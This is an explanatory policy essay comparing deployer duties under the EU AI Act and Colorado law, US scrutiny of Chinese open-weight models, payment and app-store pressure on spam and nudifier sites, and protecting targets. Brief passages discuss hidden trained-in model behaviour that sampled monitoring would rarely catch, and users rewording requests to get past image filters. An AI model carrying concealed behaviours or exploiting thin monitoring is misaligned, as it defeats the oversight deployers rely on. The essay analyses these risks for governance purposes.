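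Many sector regulators already work this way. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority judges firms largely by the outcomes they achieve for customers, and European data protection law holds organisations responsible for how they process personal data. Reed and colleagues recount how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and using its output, a principle that would apply regardless of who built the model.

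Developers also can't foresee how a model will behave in every workplace. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine as a small business. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is an anecdote, not a controlled comparison, but it gives a hospital good reason to test a system with its own staff and patients before relying on it.

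### What European law asks of deployers

Reed and colleagues summarise five main duties that Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the instructions of the system's "provider" (the Act's word for its developer), assign competent people to oversee the system, check the quality of the input data, monitor the system and keep its logs, and suspend it if risks emerge.

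Most of these are duties to take care. An employer that screens applicants with a properly supervised system doesn't break Article 26 merely because the system makes a bad recommendation. The duty to suspend is stricter. If the employer notices that the system rejects nearly everyone over fifty, it can't keep using the system while it decides what to do.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The intended use of a general-purpose assistant is hard to determine. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat such an assistant as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the provider's other materials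 suggested that those uses were feasible.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider, with a provider's heavier duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital that takes an assistant sold for office work and uses it to decide which emergency patients to treat first becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amendment the EU adopted in June 2026, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give the hospital access for testing.

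The original provider does not have to give any of this help if it has "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt its system for high-risk use. A cautious vendor will presumably say so in every contract. The clause may deter some customers, but a hospital that goes ahead anyway will have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

The Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Until December 2027, a European bank that scores borrowers with AI is mainly subject to older rules on data protection, consumer credit, equality and finance.

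### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The first version imposed a duty of reasonable care and required annual impact assessments, but the replacement drops both, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

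Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. To qualify, the output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. A score that a recruiter uses to choose whom to interview would count, even though a human makes the choice.

| When | What the deployer must do |
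|---|---|
| Before the decision | Give clear notice that it uses the technology, for which a prominent public notice is enough |
| Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Describe the decision and the technology's part in it in plain language, and explain the person's rights |
| When the person asks | Explain how to correct wrong personal data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable |
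| For three years afterwards | Keep records that demonstrate compliance |

The law requires the human reviewer to have training and the authority to overturn the decision, to consider the primary evidence, and not to simply default to the system's output.

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, and only to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data. Colorado exempts neither small organisations nor nonprofits, so a two-person letting agency there that scores prospective tenants has the same basic duties as a national bank.

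Colorado also requires developers to give deployers documents on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, but only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the system for consequential decisions. An employer that downloads a general-purpose open-weight model and adapts it to rank applicants probably can't demand anything from the model's developer. The employer isn't itself a developer under the law, as long as it keeps the system for its own use. It must explain its decisions with whatever it can find out itself, but the law doesn't require it to pass on technical details it never received.

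Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, deployers and developers get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). But a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in April 2026 has suspended enforcement. The legal news site LawFuel reported in June that the suspension also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days after the state completes its rules to file that request.

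The state held a hearing on its draft rules on 26 October and must adopt final ones by 1 January. If it adopts them on the last day, xAI can wait until 29 January to file, and the court will need time to decide. Colorado's duties will therefore probably begin before the state can enforce them. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. That promise isn't binding, as Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Consumer groups including EPIC asked the state for stronger rules at the same stage.

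### Three companies and their Chinese models

Neither Colorado nor the EU makes every deployer trace where its models came from. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating the origins of deployers' models before publishing a joint report on 20 November 2026. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Most of the facts about how these companies use the models came from the companies themselves, although three companies are too few to represent American business and the chairmen set out to warn the public about China.

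Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant for guests and hosts that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses.

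Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. An official who searched their purchase records for Chinese AI suppliers would have found nothing, because the weights are free and companies pay only whoever supplies the computing. A bill for chip time doesn't have to show which model ran on the chips. The amounts can also be very small, and DoorDash could have reached the $5,000 mark with each of the 25 families for $125,000 in total.

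Anysphere's customers had even less information. The company sold its flagship Composer 2 model under its own name, but had built it on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

The committees compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They warn that removing Chinese models would also take years (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash's evidence supports this only in part. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately in most other uses. A national removal might still take years, mainly because many companies would first have to find out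 which products contain a Chinese model. Models are harder to trace than network equipment because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

### What Airbnb can know about its assistant

Suppose Airbnb's assistant can answer questions, propose refunds and pass difficult cases to staff. The table divides the relevant facts between Airbnb and Alibaba.

| Fact | Airbnb | Alibaba |
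|---|---|---|
| Which customer data and tools the assistant can reach | Knows | Doesn't know |
| What guests ask and which answers cause trouble | Can learn from logs and complaints | Doesn't know, since the model runs on servers in the United States |
| How customisation changed the model | Knows what it did and can test the results | Doesn't know |
| What went into the original training | Knows only what Alibaba publishes | Knows |
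| What Alibaba's own safety tests found | Knows only what Alibaba publishes | Knows |
| Whether someone trained in a hidden behaviour | Can look, with little chance of finding it | May know |

The first three rows are enough for a useful set of duties. Airbnb could tell guests that they are dealing with AI, test each new version on old support cases in several languages, and record which version gave each answer. It could limit the refunds the assistant may grant without human approval. It could also keep a simpler system ready so staff can switch the assistant off when something goes wrong.

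Monitoring works well for common errors. If staff read 1 percent of the exchanges, they would read 800 a day, which would take five people a full working day at three minutes each. An error that affects one exchange in a thousand would occur about 80 times a day, and staff would see around 24 cases a month, enough to notice a pattern.

Monitoring is almost useless for catching very rare errors. A hidden behaviour that appears once in ten million exchanges would occur about every 125 days, and people reading a 1 percent sample would wait 34 years on average to see it. Airbnb also couldn't truthfully certify what data Alibaba had used. If a law required that certificate, Airbnb would either make a false statement or stop using Alibaba's model.

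The committees acknowledge that hosting the model in the United States substantially reduces the risk that customer data goes directly to China. They worry more about behaviour and security flaws that ordinary tests might miss, but neither deployer law would do much about those here. Colorado excludes routine customer service triage, and holiday bookings probably aren't among its covered areas. The assistant also seems to fall outside the EU's high-risk categories. Both laws select systems by the importance of the decision, while the committees select them by the origin of the model, so a system can fall outside both laws and still worry the committees.

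### What deployer duties miss

Lack of skill is the most obvious problem. A letting agency can't hire people who understand language models, as Airbnb can, so a rule requiring the agency to test its model will mostly produce paperwork.

Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring can also hurt the company that does it. If a bank looks for bias in its lending system and finds some, it has created evidence that it knew. The same finding might show a breach of financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act. A bank that never looks can claim it didn't know about the bias. Regulators can reduce this incentive not to look by treating companies that report their own failures more leniently, as Britain's data protection regulator promises to do. Colorado's 60-day period to fix violations should help a little in the same way.

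Criminals would ignore a duty to supervise AI responsibly. Requiring a risk assessment would not have stopped whoever used a Chinese model to break into South Korean banks this autumn. A law regulating AI use can increase the penalties for fraud and hacking, but both are already crimes.

Duties on deployers also take effect too late to address dangers that arise before any business adopts a model, such as the theft of unreleased weights or the publication of a model like Zhipu's.

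Good conduct by every deployer may not be enough when they all depend on the same model. Reed and colleagues warn that financial firms' agents may converge on the same strategy if they are built on similar models, even without any agreement between the firms. If a hundred funds' agents all decide to sell within a few minutes, each decision might look defensible in that fund's records while the market collapses. Supervisors would need to monitor the whole sector to catch the problem.

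Britain has a partial remedy for dependence on a few suppliers. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves annually, test how they would cope with disruption and take part in incident exercises. These rules could work for a cloud company that runs a model for fifty banks, but they are much less useful if each bank downloads the same open-weight model, because the model's developer may not supply the banks with any service.

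### Procurement, inventories, contracts and insurance

Defenders of use-based regulation can reply that deployers have ways to get information they lack, and that the law can push them to do so. The committees propose to start with the government's own purchases. They want to keep models developed in China out of federal contract work and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A purchasing rule is easier to enforce than a general ban because a contractor who breaks it can lose the contract.

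It also shows why a contractor needs an inventory. A firm whose programmers used Composer 2 would have broken such a rule without knowing it, at least until the link to Moonshot became public. The committees therefore recommend an "AI bill of materials", which would help buyers identify the models used in a product and trace their origins. To be useful, an entry would need to name the original developer, the version, everyone who later modified the model, and the company that runs it.

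DoorDash's figures suggest that a large company can compile most of this inventory at modest cost, since DoorDash could already list the Chinese model families it had deployed above $5,000. A supplier could still lie about a model's ancestry, but an inspector with both sets of weights could often detect this. A buyer can't tell from an inventory whether a model is safe. Like a host's lineage records, an inventory is useful when researchers find a flaw in an original model such as Qwen, because every company that depends on Qwen can then find the affected systems in an afternoon.

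The ban itself is cruder, because it would stop a contractor from summarising public documents with Qwen on an isolated server while allowing an American derivative with worse security. Officials would also have to decide when a Chinese model retrained by an American company stops being Chinese. Testing each model for the job would be better targeted, but no test can yet rule out hidden behaviour, so a ban may be reasonable for a small number of very sensitive systems. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will otherwise ignore security to save money.

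A company that pays for its AI model can use the contract to get information from the supplier. Britain's financial regulator already requires firms that outsource computing to make sure the supplier discloses serious problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives auditors access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that cloud companies responded by offering special terms to financial customers. Suppliers of AI agents will probably resist making promises about performance, because an agent's mistakes are hard to predict. Airbnb has no contract with Alibaba, but it could pay another company to test and maintain a version of Alibaba's Qwen and to accept some liability for faults.

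Insurers might do some of a regulator's work. An insurer that covers a hospital's AI errors has a reason to ask for an inventory, test results and limits on what the system may do, and can charge more if these are poor. To set a sensible price, it must know how often systems fail and how much of the loss its customer will bear. Colorado's change of law helps with the second. The original law made developers and deployers jointly liable, while the new one divides fault between them, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. If a court awards a rejected applicant $1 million and assigns 30 percent of the fault to the employer, the employer's insurer can expect to pay $300,000. The applicant may never collect the other $700,000 if the developer is abroad. Insurers would also face the risk that one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in the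 same week.

### Dividing duties along the chain

Most people who have studied deployer duties closely want both deployers and developers to have duties. Wang would let governments or developers block the release of a dangerous frontier model, but would leave the deployer to decide whether an agent may take a particular action. If an agent at a bank proposes to send a customer's file to an outside lawyer, the model's developer doesn't know what the bank's contracts allow or who has to approve the transfer. The bank would also have to explain any mistake to the customer.

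Wang tests this division against six criteria, and five favour the deployer. The score deserves little weight, because Wang works for a private company and uses the paper to promote his own system for recording and approving agents' actions. Two of the criteria, that governance should work across different software and leave lasting evidence, are selling points of that system. But even without the system, it is useful to distinguish between deciding whether a model is safe to release and deciding whether it may do something in a particular workplace.

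Gardhouse and colleagues add that some protections work better inside the model. If a model tends to reveal sensitive data memorised in training, its developer can fix this more reliably than a thousand companies each building a filter. They also point out that the AI Act mostly leaves out the companies that maintain the outside tools agents rely on, such as payment services and databases. These companies are neither model providers nor system providers, and the Act relies largely on contracts to get information from them.

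For Airbnb's assistant, a sensible division of duties would have Alibaba publish its model's safety tests and known weaknesses, and have Airbnb test its own changes, limit what the assistant can do and review the assistant's mistakes. Any company supplying the assistant's tools would report faults that could make the assistant act wrongly. But American regulators can't easily make Alibaba do its part.

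A deployer law can still put pressure on developers beyond a regulator's reach. It could bar banks and hospitals from using a model for important decisions unless the developer, or another company that has examined the model, provides specified test results and accepts responsibility for their accuracy. Businesses could keep using undocumented models for low-stakes work such as sorting support tickets. The law would do nothing about criminals, and some small developers would lose customers because they couldn't afford the tests. But Alibaba wants business customers, and it might publish the results to avoid losing European banks.

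## The case for regulating app stores, search engines and payment firms

A law on deployers works on a company like Airbnb because it has an address, a reputation and a lot to lose. The law may not work on a website that makes fake nude images from people's photographs, because its operator can be anonymous, live abroad, have little to lose and ignore regulators. But the operator still needs customers, who have to find the site and, if it is to make money, pay for it.

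Supporters of regulating distribution channels argue that a product does little harm if nobody can find, install or pay for it, even if its maker stays anonymous. They would put duties on app stores, search engines, advertising networks and payment firms. The largest of these companies are few and easy for a regulator to find. They also don't have to understand a model, as a host testing it does. A payment firm, for example, only needs to know that a merchant sells something illegal.

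### The banks behind spam

The best evidence for this view comes from *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study in which Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find every service that a spammer needs to make money. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the websites behind them, and placed more than 100 orders with shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software.

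One order shows how many companies a single sale involved. A network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a site with a Russian domain name, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page ran on a machine in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan took the money. Ten days later a package arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

Levchenko and colleagues asked how many sales depended on the same few suppliers of each service, and how easily a spammer could replace a supplier that refused to cooperate.

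| Service | Concentration | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | One Russian company registered almost 40 percent of the domains | A new name could cost less than $1 |
| Web hosting | One Romanian company hosted just over 10 percent of the web servers | Hosts that ignored complaints charged as little as $30 a month |
| Card payments | Three banks served more than 95 percent of the goods | A new account meant setup fees, background checks and a long wait |

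Banks were hard to replace because few would knowingly accept such risky merchants, and only Visa and Mastercard reached most Western shoppers. The researchers didn't buy from every site, so the 95 percent figure rests on the assumption that shops of the same brand used the same bank. Their test orders supported this, with two small exceptions.

### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Brand owners soon tried the remedy this research suggested. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and the White House helped brand owners and payment firms agree on a faster way to handle complaints. A brand owner would order its own product from a suspicious shop. The card network would use the transaction to identify the shop's bank, then tell the bank to deal with the shop or face fines.

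For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues spent two years following 40 affiliate programmes, the businesses that run such shops and pay spammers a commission. They repeatedly placed orders and recorded which merchant account took the money. After a brand owner complained about an account, it nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The table compares what happened at the next order after an account closed, with and without such a complaint.

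| At the next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used another account at the same bank | 36 percent | 10 percent |
| The seller used a different bank | 45 percent | 69 percent |
| No further order succeeded | 18 percent | 21 percent |

Complaints mostly made sellers change banks. Sellers were only slightly more likely to stop taking payments altogether after a complaint than without one, and pharmacies were less likely to (4 of 32 accounts after a complaint, 26 of 141 without one). But changing banks was expensive, because banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for three to six months, and a seller forced to leave could lose more than $1 million.

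Pirated software sellers did much worse. For 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, no further order succeeded after the account closed. The same was true of 8 of the 44 other accounts. These numbers are small, but sellers' messages support them. In November 2011 one programme told its affiliates it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum later reported that all the software programmes had closed. Isolated account closures only raised sellers' costs, but McCoy and colleagues think this campaign worked because brand owners targeted every software programme and pursued each new account.

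The pharmacies that survived found ways around the rules, some of which hurt their sales. Several demanded identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, and one affiliate complained that only about 10 percent of orders now went through. Others disguised what they sold. In 2010 almost 90 percent of pharmacy transactions carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70 percent carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through a car rental agency in Spain. Some sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success, though shoppers were much less familiar with Bitcoin in 2012 than they are now.

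Payment pressure has also been effective against sellers whose victims aren't their customers. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied services that knock websites offline for a fee and found that payment pressure limited their operators and made it riskier for them to accept payments.

AI undressing tools, often called nudifiers, are a business of this kind. Mantzarlis (2025) estimated for Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that the trade may be worth up to $36 million a year.

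### The EU's ban on nudifiers

Nudifiers had spread for years, but the chatbot Grok drew the most public attention to the problem. Early in 2026, people used Grok to make large numbers of sexual deepfakes, including some of children (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). In June, the European Parliament approved a ban on nudifiers by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) added the ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and it began to apply on 2 December.

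The AI Act ban covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, and those that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions that determine who breaks the law.

A provider breaks the rule by putting a system on the market that is meant to produce such material. It also does so if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

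A company that sells a general image editor breaks the law if the editor will undress anyone on request, even if the company never advertised that use. A furniture shop that uses the same editor to change the colour of its sofas does not break the law, and neither does a user who produces a nude by accident.

The ban may not cover everyone who uses an app to make such images, although Stanciuc writes that it does. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate may fall under criminal law instead.

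The regulation protects lawful work by limiting the ban. It doesn't cover cartoons, virtual fitting rooms that keep intimate parts covered, or doctors' anatomical simulations. Someone may brighten an existing nude photograph, because this doesn't expose any more of the person. A service designed to make realistic nudes with consent can stay on the market, but the recitals (the explanations that precede the legal text) call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured.

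### General-purpose models and the people who host them

The Commission published draft guidelines on the bans on 2 December and will accept comments until 8 January 2027. Until the guidelines are final, companies have to rely mainly on the regulation, which doesn't prohibit the ability to generate nudes. Its recitals explicitly allow developers to build that ability, as long as they don't supply it to the public without adequate safeguards.

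The recitals list measures a provider might use, such as removing certain images from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and responding to reports of abuse. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing it. A provider also has to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them, but not for those that need significant technical modification. This matters for open-weight models because a provider should expect users to try defeating a filter by rewording a request, but has a much better defence if someone has to retrain the model.

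A developer can't repair weights it has already published, so the European Union's recitals call for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and cite open-source releases as an example. Köver explains that someone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards becomes responsible for the modified system, which counts as a new development. This partly addresses a warning from the civil society group AlgorithmWatch that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would cripple research and leave the market to a few large companies.

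Model hosts are harder to classify, because the ban's conditions name only providers and deployers, and a platform that only stores weights isn't clearly either. A platform that also runs an undressing tool for the public, as AI Forensics found Hugging Face doing, is in a weaker position, but a regulator would still have to show that the platform, not just the tool's author, supplied the system. It would help if the final guidelines settled this point.

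### Fines for operators, questions for app stores

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. In Germany, the responsible authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which according to Köver has received more than 40 new positions for its work on AI. People can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies instead. A nudifier with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. Even if one company earned the entire $36 million that Indicator estimated, it could still count as medium-sized, and its maximum fine would be about $2.5 million. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by the hotline network INHOPE, explains that the ban applies to providers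 outside the EU that offer their systems there, but an authority must still find them before it can collect a fine.

Large distributors are easier to find. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, which already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks. The Commission asked the companies whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they do to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. App stores are often the main way people reach nudification apps, according to the Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

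These requests create a record that the Commission can use if it later opens a case, though they are not accusations of lawbreaking or orders to remove an app. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, so Google and Apple have far more to lose than the operator of a small nudifier.

None of the four requests went to a bank or card network in that role, although the spam research found that payments were the scarcest service. The Commission chose the recipients it did because it was using the Digital Services Act, which gives it strong powers over the largest platforms and search engines, and card networks don't belong to either group.

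App review can also miss features that an app hides. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) reported in November on apps and websites that posed as harmless services for pet portraits, language lessons or fitness but could secretly switch on explicit image and video generators. A reviewer who opens such an app on the day its maker submits it may see only the harmless service. A store could catch more of these apps by testing them again after approval and by opening them through advertisements, as customers would.

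### Nine of the ten largest sites

On the morning of 2 December, Indicator found that nine of the ten most visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that the sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of the more than 38 million they received worldwide.

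The sites' main response to the law seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. A user's tick doesn't prove that the person in the photograph consented, so it seems unlikely to meet the standard of reliable proof set out in the recitals.

Mantzarlis and his colleague Benjamin Shultz also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected the picture over its content. Without payment, eight began undressing the person and six displayed a nude result.

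Using a picture of an invented person was ethical, but it limits the finding. The ban protects identifiable people, so making that nude was probably legal. A site could in theory accept invented faces and reject real ones. Nothing in the test suggests that any site does this, but an outsider can't rule it out without uploading a real person's photograph. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either full access to how these sites process pictures or legal protection for tests that use photographs donated for the purpose.

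A test on the first day also can't show whether the ban works. Authorities hadn't had time to investigate a complaint or order a site to close, and the October visits came before the ban applied. The test does show that most of these businesses didn't leave the European market in advance, despite more than four months' notice since the regulation's publication in July. It is mainly useful as a baseline. If Indicator or a regulator repeats the test in June, a fall in European visits while visits from elsewhere hold steady would be good evidence that the ban had an effect.

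### Companies that serve these sites

Mantzarlis found that the sites still rely on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta was carrying advertisements for the platform behind one of them. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, though the label could be wrong. Qwen is Alibaba's family of models, which Airbnb also uses.

Websites that publish sexual deepfakes depend on many of the same companies as the tools that make them. To study the suppliers behind such sites, Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale examined 400 web addresses in February and March 2026. They found 88 sites hosting AI-generated intimate images of people who hadn't consented, 38 of which existed for that purpose (Cole, *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, 2026). Cloudflare was the most common hosting provider, Google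 the most common supplier of security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail the most common email provider, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026).

The spam study gives a reason to be cautious about treating these companies like the three banks. Spammers' domain names were also concentrated at one registrar, but this mattered little because a new name was so cheap. A site that loses Proton Mail can open an email account elsewhere within minutes. Losing Cloudflare is more disruptive, since Cloudflare absorbs attacks and often hides which company hosts a site, but competitors offer similar services. Search engines and app stores may be harder to replace than hosts because so few of them have a mass audience, so a nudifier removed from Google Search can't easily reach as many people through another search engine.

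Governments outside the EU have started to put pressure on the same channels. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers and search engines stop serving a site that breaks the Act. A court can also order internet providers and app stores to block access. The Act covers social platforms, search engines and sites that publish pornography, so whether it applies to a nudifier may depend on how the tool works.

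American measures are less systematic. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to search engines and payment firms asking for stronger action against sexual deepfakes, but the letters weren't binding. The Justice Department has gone further by seizing domains that published forged nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*. A seizure takes a site offline at once, but its operator can return under another name if the images and customers remain.

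### Overblocking and private censorship

App stores, search engines and payment firms, like model hosts, have a reason to drop anything doubtful, because a large fine would cost them far more than any one small seller brings in. An app store worried about nudifiers could also reject virtual fitting rooms, figure-drawing aids and medical software that the EU's ban deliberately allows. In July 2025 the game store itch.io hid all its adult games from search and browsing after payment firms raised concerns about some of them. Civitai came under similar pressure that year.

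Rules for whole categories of business are especially crude. When Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, many dishonest pharmacies began using a false code, and the extra scrutiny fell on honest ones that used the correct code. A duty to stop serving named sites is better targeted. It also addresses a complaint from the companies, since Google said it couldn't investigate the deepfake sites in the 2026 study without the specific domains, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026). A regulator could send Google the list privately to avoid advertising the sites.

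Critics also object to letting private companies decide what people may publish or sell. A seller cut off by both large card networks has almost no alternative, and neither network has to hold a hearing. The EU's lawmakers defend the nudifier ban as a justified limit on free expression because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented. This is a strong defence of the ban, but it doesn't extend to an app store's guess about which apps the ban covers.

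Britain leaves the decision to a court. This protects lawful businesses, but the operator of an unlawful one can move several times before a judge rules. For payments, a law could allow somewhat faster action and still preserve the hearing. Banks already hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue, and the law could require them to hold all of it for a few weeks while an authority decides. The hold would stop a guilty seller from taking the money to another bank, and an innocent seller would get it back. The seller would still need enough cash to survive the wait, so the authority should have a short deadline.

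### Harms without customers

Cutting off payments to sites that generate fake nudes can reduce abuse even by people who never pay. Six of the ten sites that Indicator tested gave away at least one nude, so someone could make a fake nude of a colleague without reaching the payment page. But a commercial site offers free samples to attract subscribers and has to pay for the computing. If no one can pay to subscribe, the operator has little reason to keep offering them. This argument fails when the operator doesn't want money, or when a user runs a downloaded open-weight image model at home.

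It fails more seriously for the dangers that frontier AI laws address. An attacker who used Zhipu's model to break into a power company wouldn't need an app store, advertising or paying customers, and neither would a person seeking help with a pathogen. Distribution duties could apply in such cases only where someone sells the dangerous ability as a service, as the attackers-for-hire in Park's study did. Search engines could hide the pages that offer a dangerous model for download, but the people most determined to misuse it would probably already have the link.

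## The case for protecting targets instead of policing the supply of AI

A power company can make an attack harder even when no intermediary can stop someone with a downloaded model from attempting one. It can repair its software, disconnect the machines that run the grid from the internet, and practise restoring supply after a failure. These measures work regardless of who trained the attacker's model.

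Protecting targets is a form of what Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Adaptation means reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

They divide the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation applies to the last three. For example, a criminal might use a model to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its staff's contact details. It can make the attempt less likely to succeed by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few of them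 open sensitive files. If it has planted false documents among the real ones, a successful thief gains less.

### Why supply controls weaken

The argument starts from the falling cost of training AI models. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability might therefore one day apply to private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

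In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping novices engineer smallpox. A fixed capability becomes cheaper to reproduce every year. She imagines a world in which a bomb requires less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large plot of land a suspect. Inspections in that world would become more intrusive and less effective.

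Compute providers lose influence for a related reason. Ansari reports an argument by a writer named Alexander that efficient open-weight models make control through computing power partly obsolete, because people no longer have to run capable models at a few cloud companies. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, report that a Qwen model with about four billion parameters performed as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, when researchers let it do more computation for each answer. Alexander's argument applies only to abilities that already exist in open weights, because training a new frontier model still takes a cluster that a provider can hardly overlook.

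In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also object on grounds of liberty. They argue that to contain capable models, a government would have to restrict open weights and even paid access, probably through licences, and that one breakthrough in cheap training could still defeat the effort. They compare this to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

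*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also compares model weights to encryption but reaches a different conclusion. It proposes moving controls into the chips, because chips are physical and inspectors can find them.

### The time before an ability spreads

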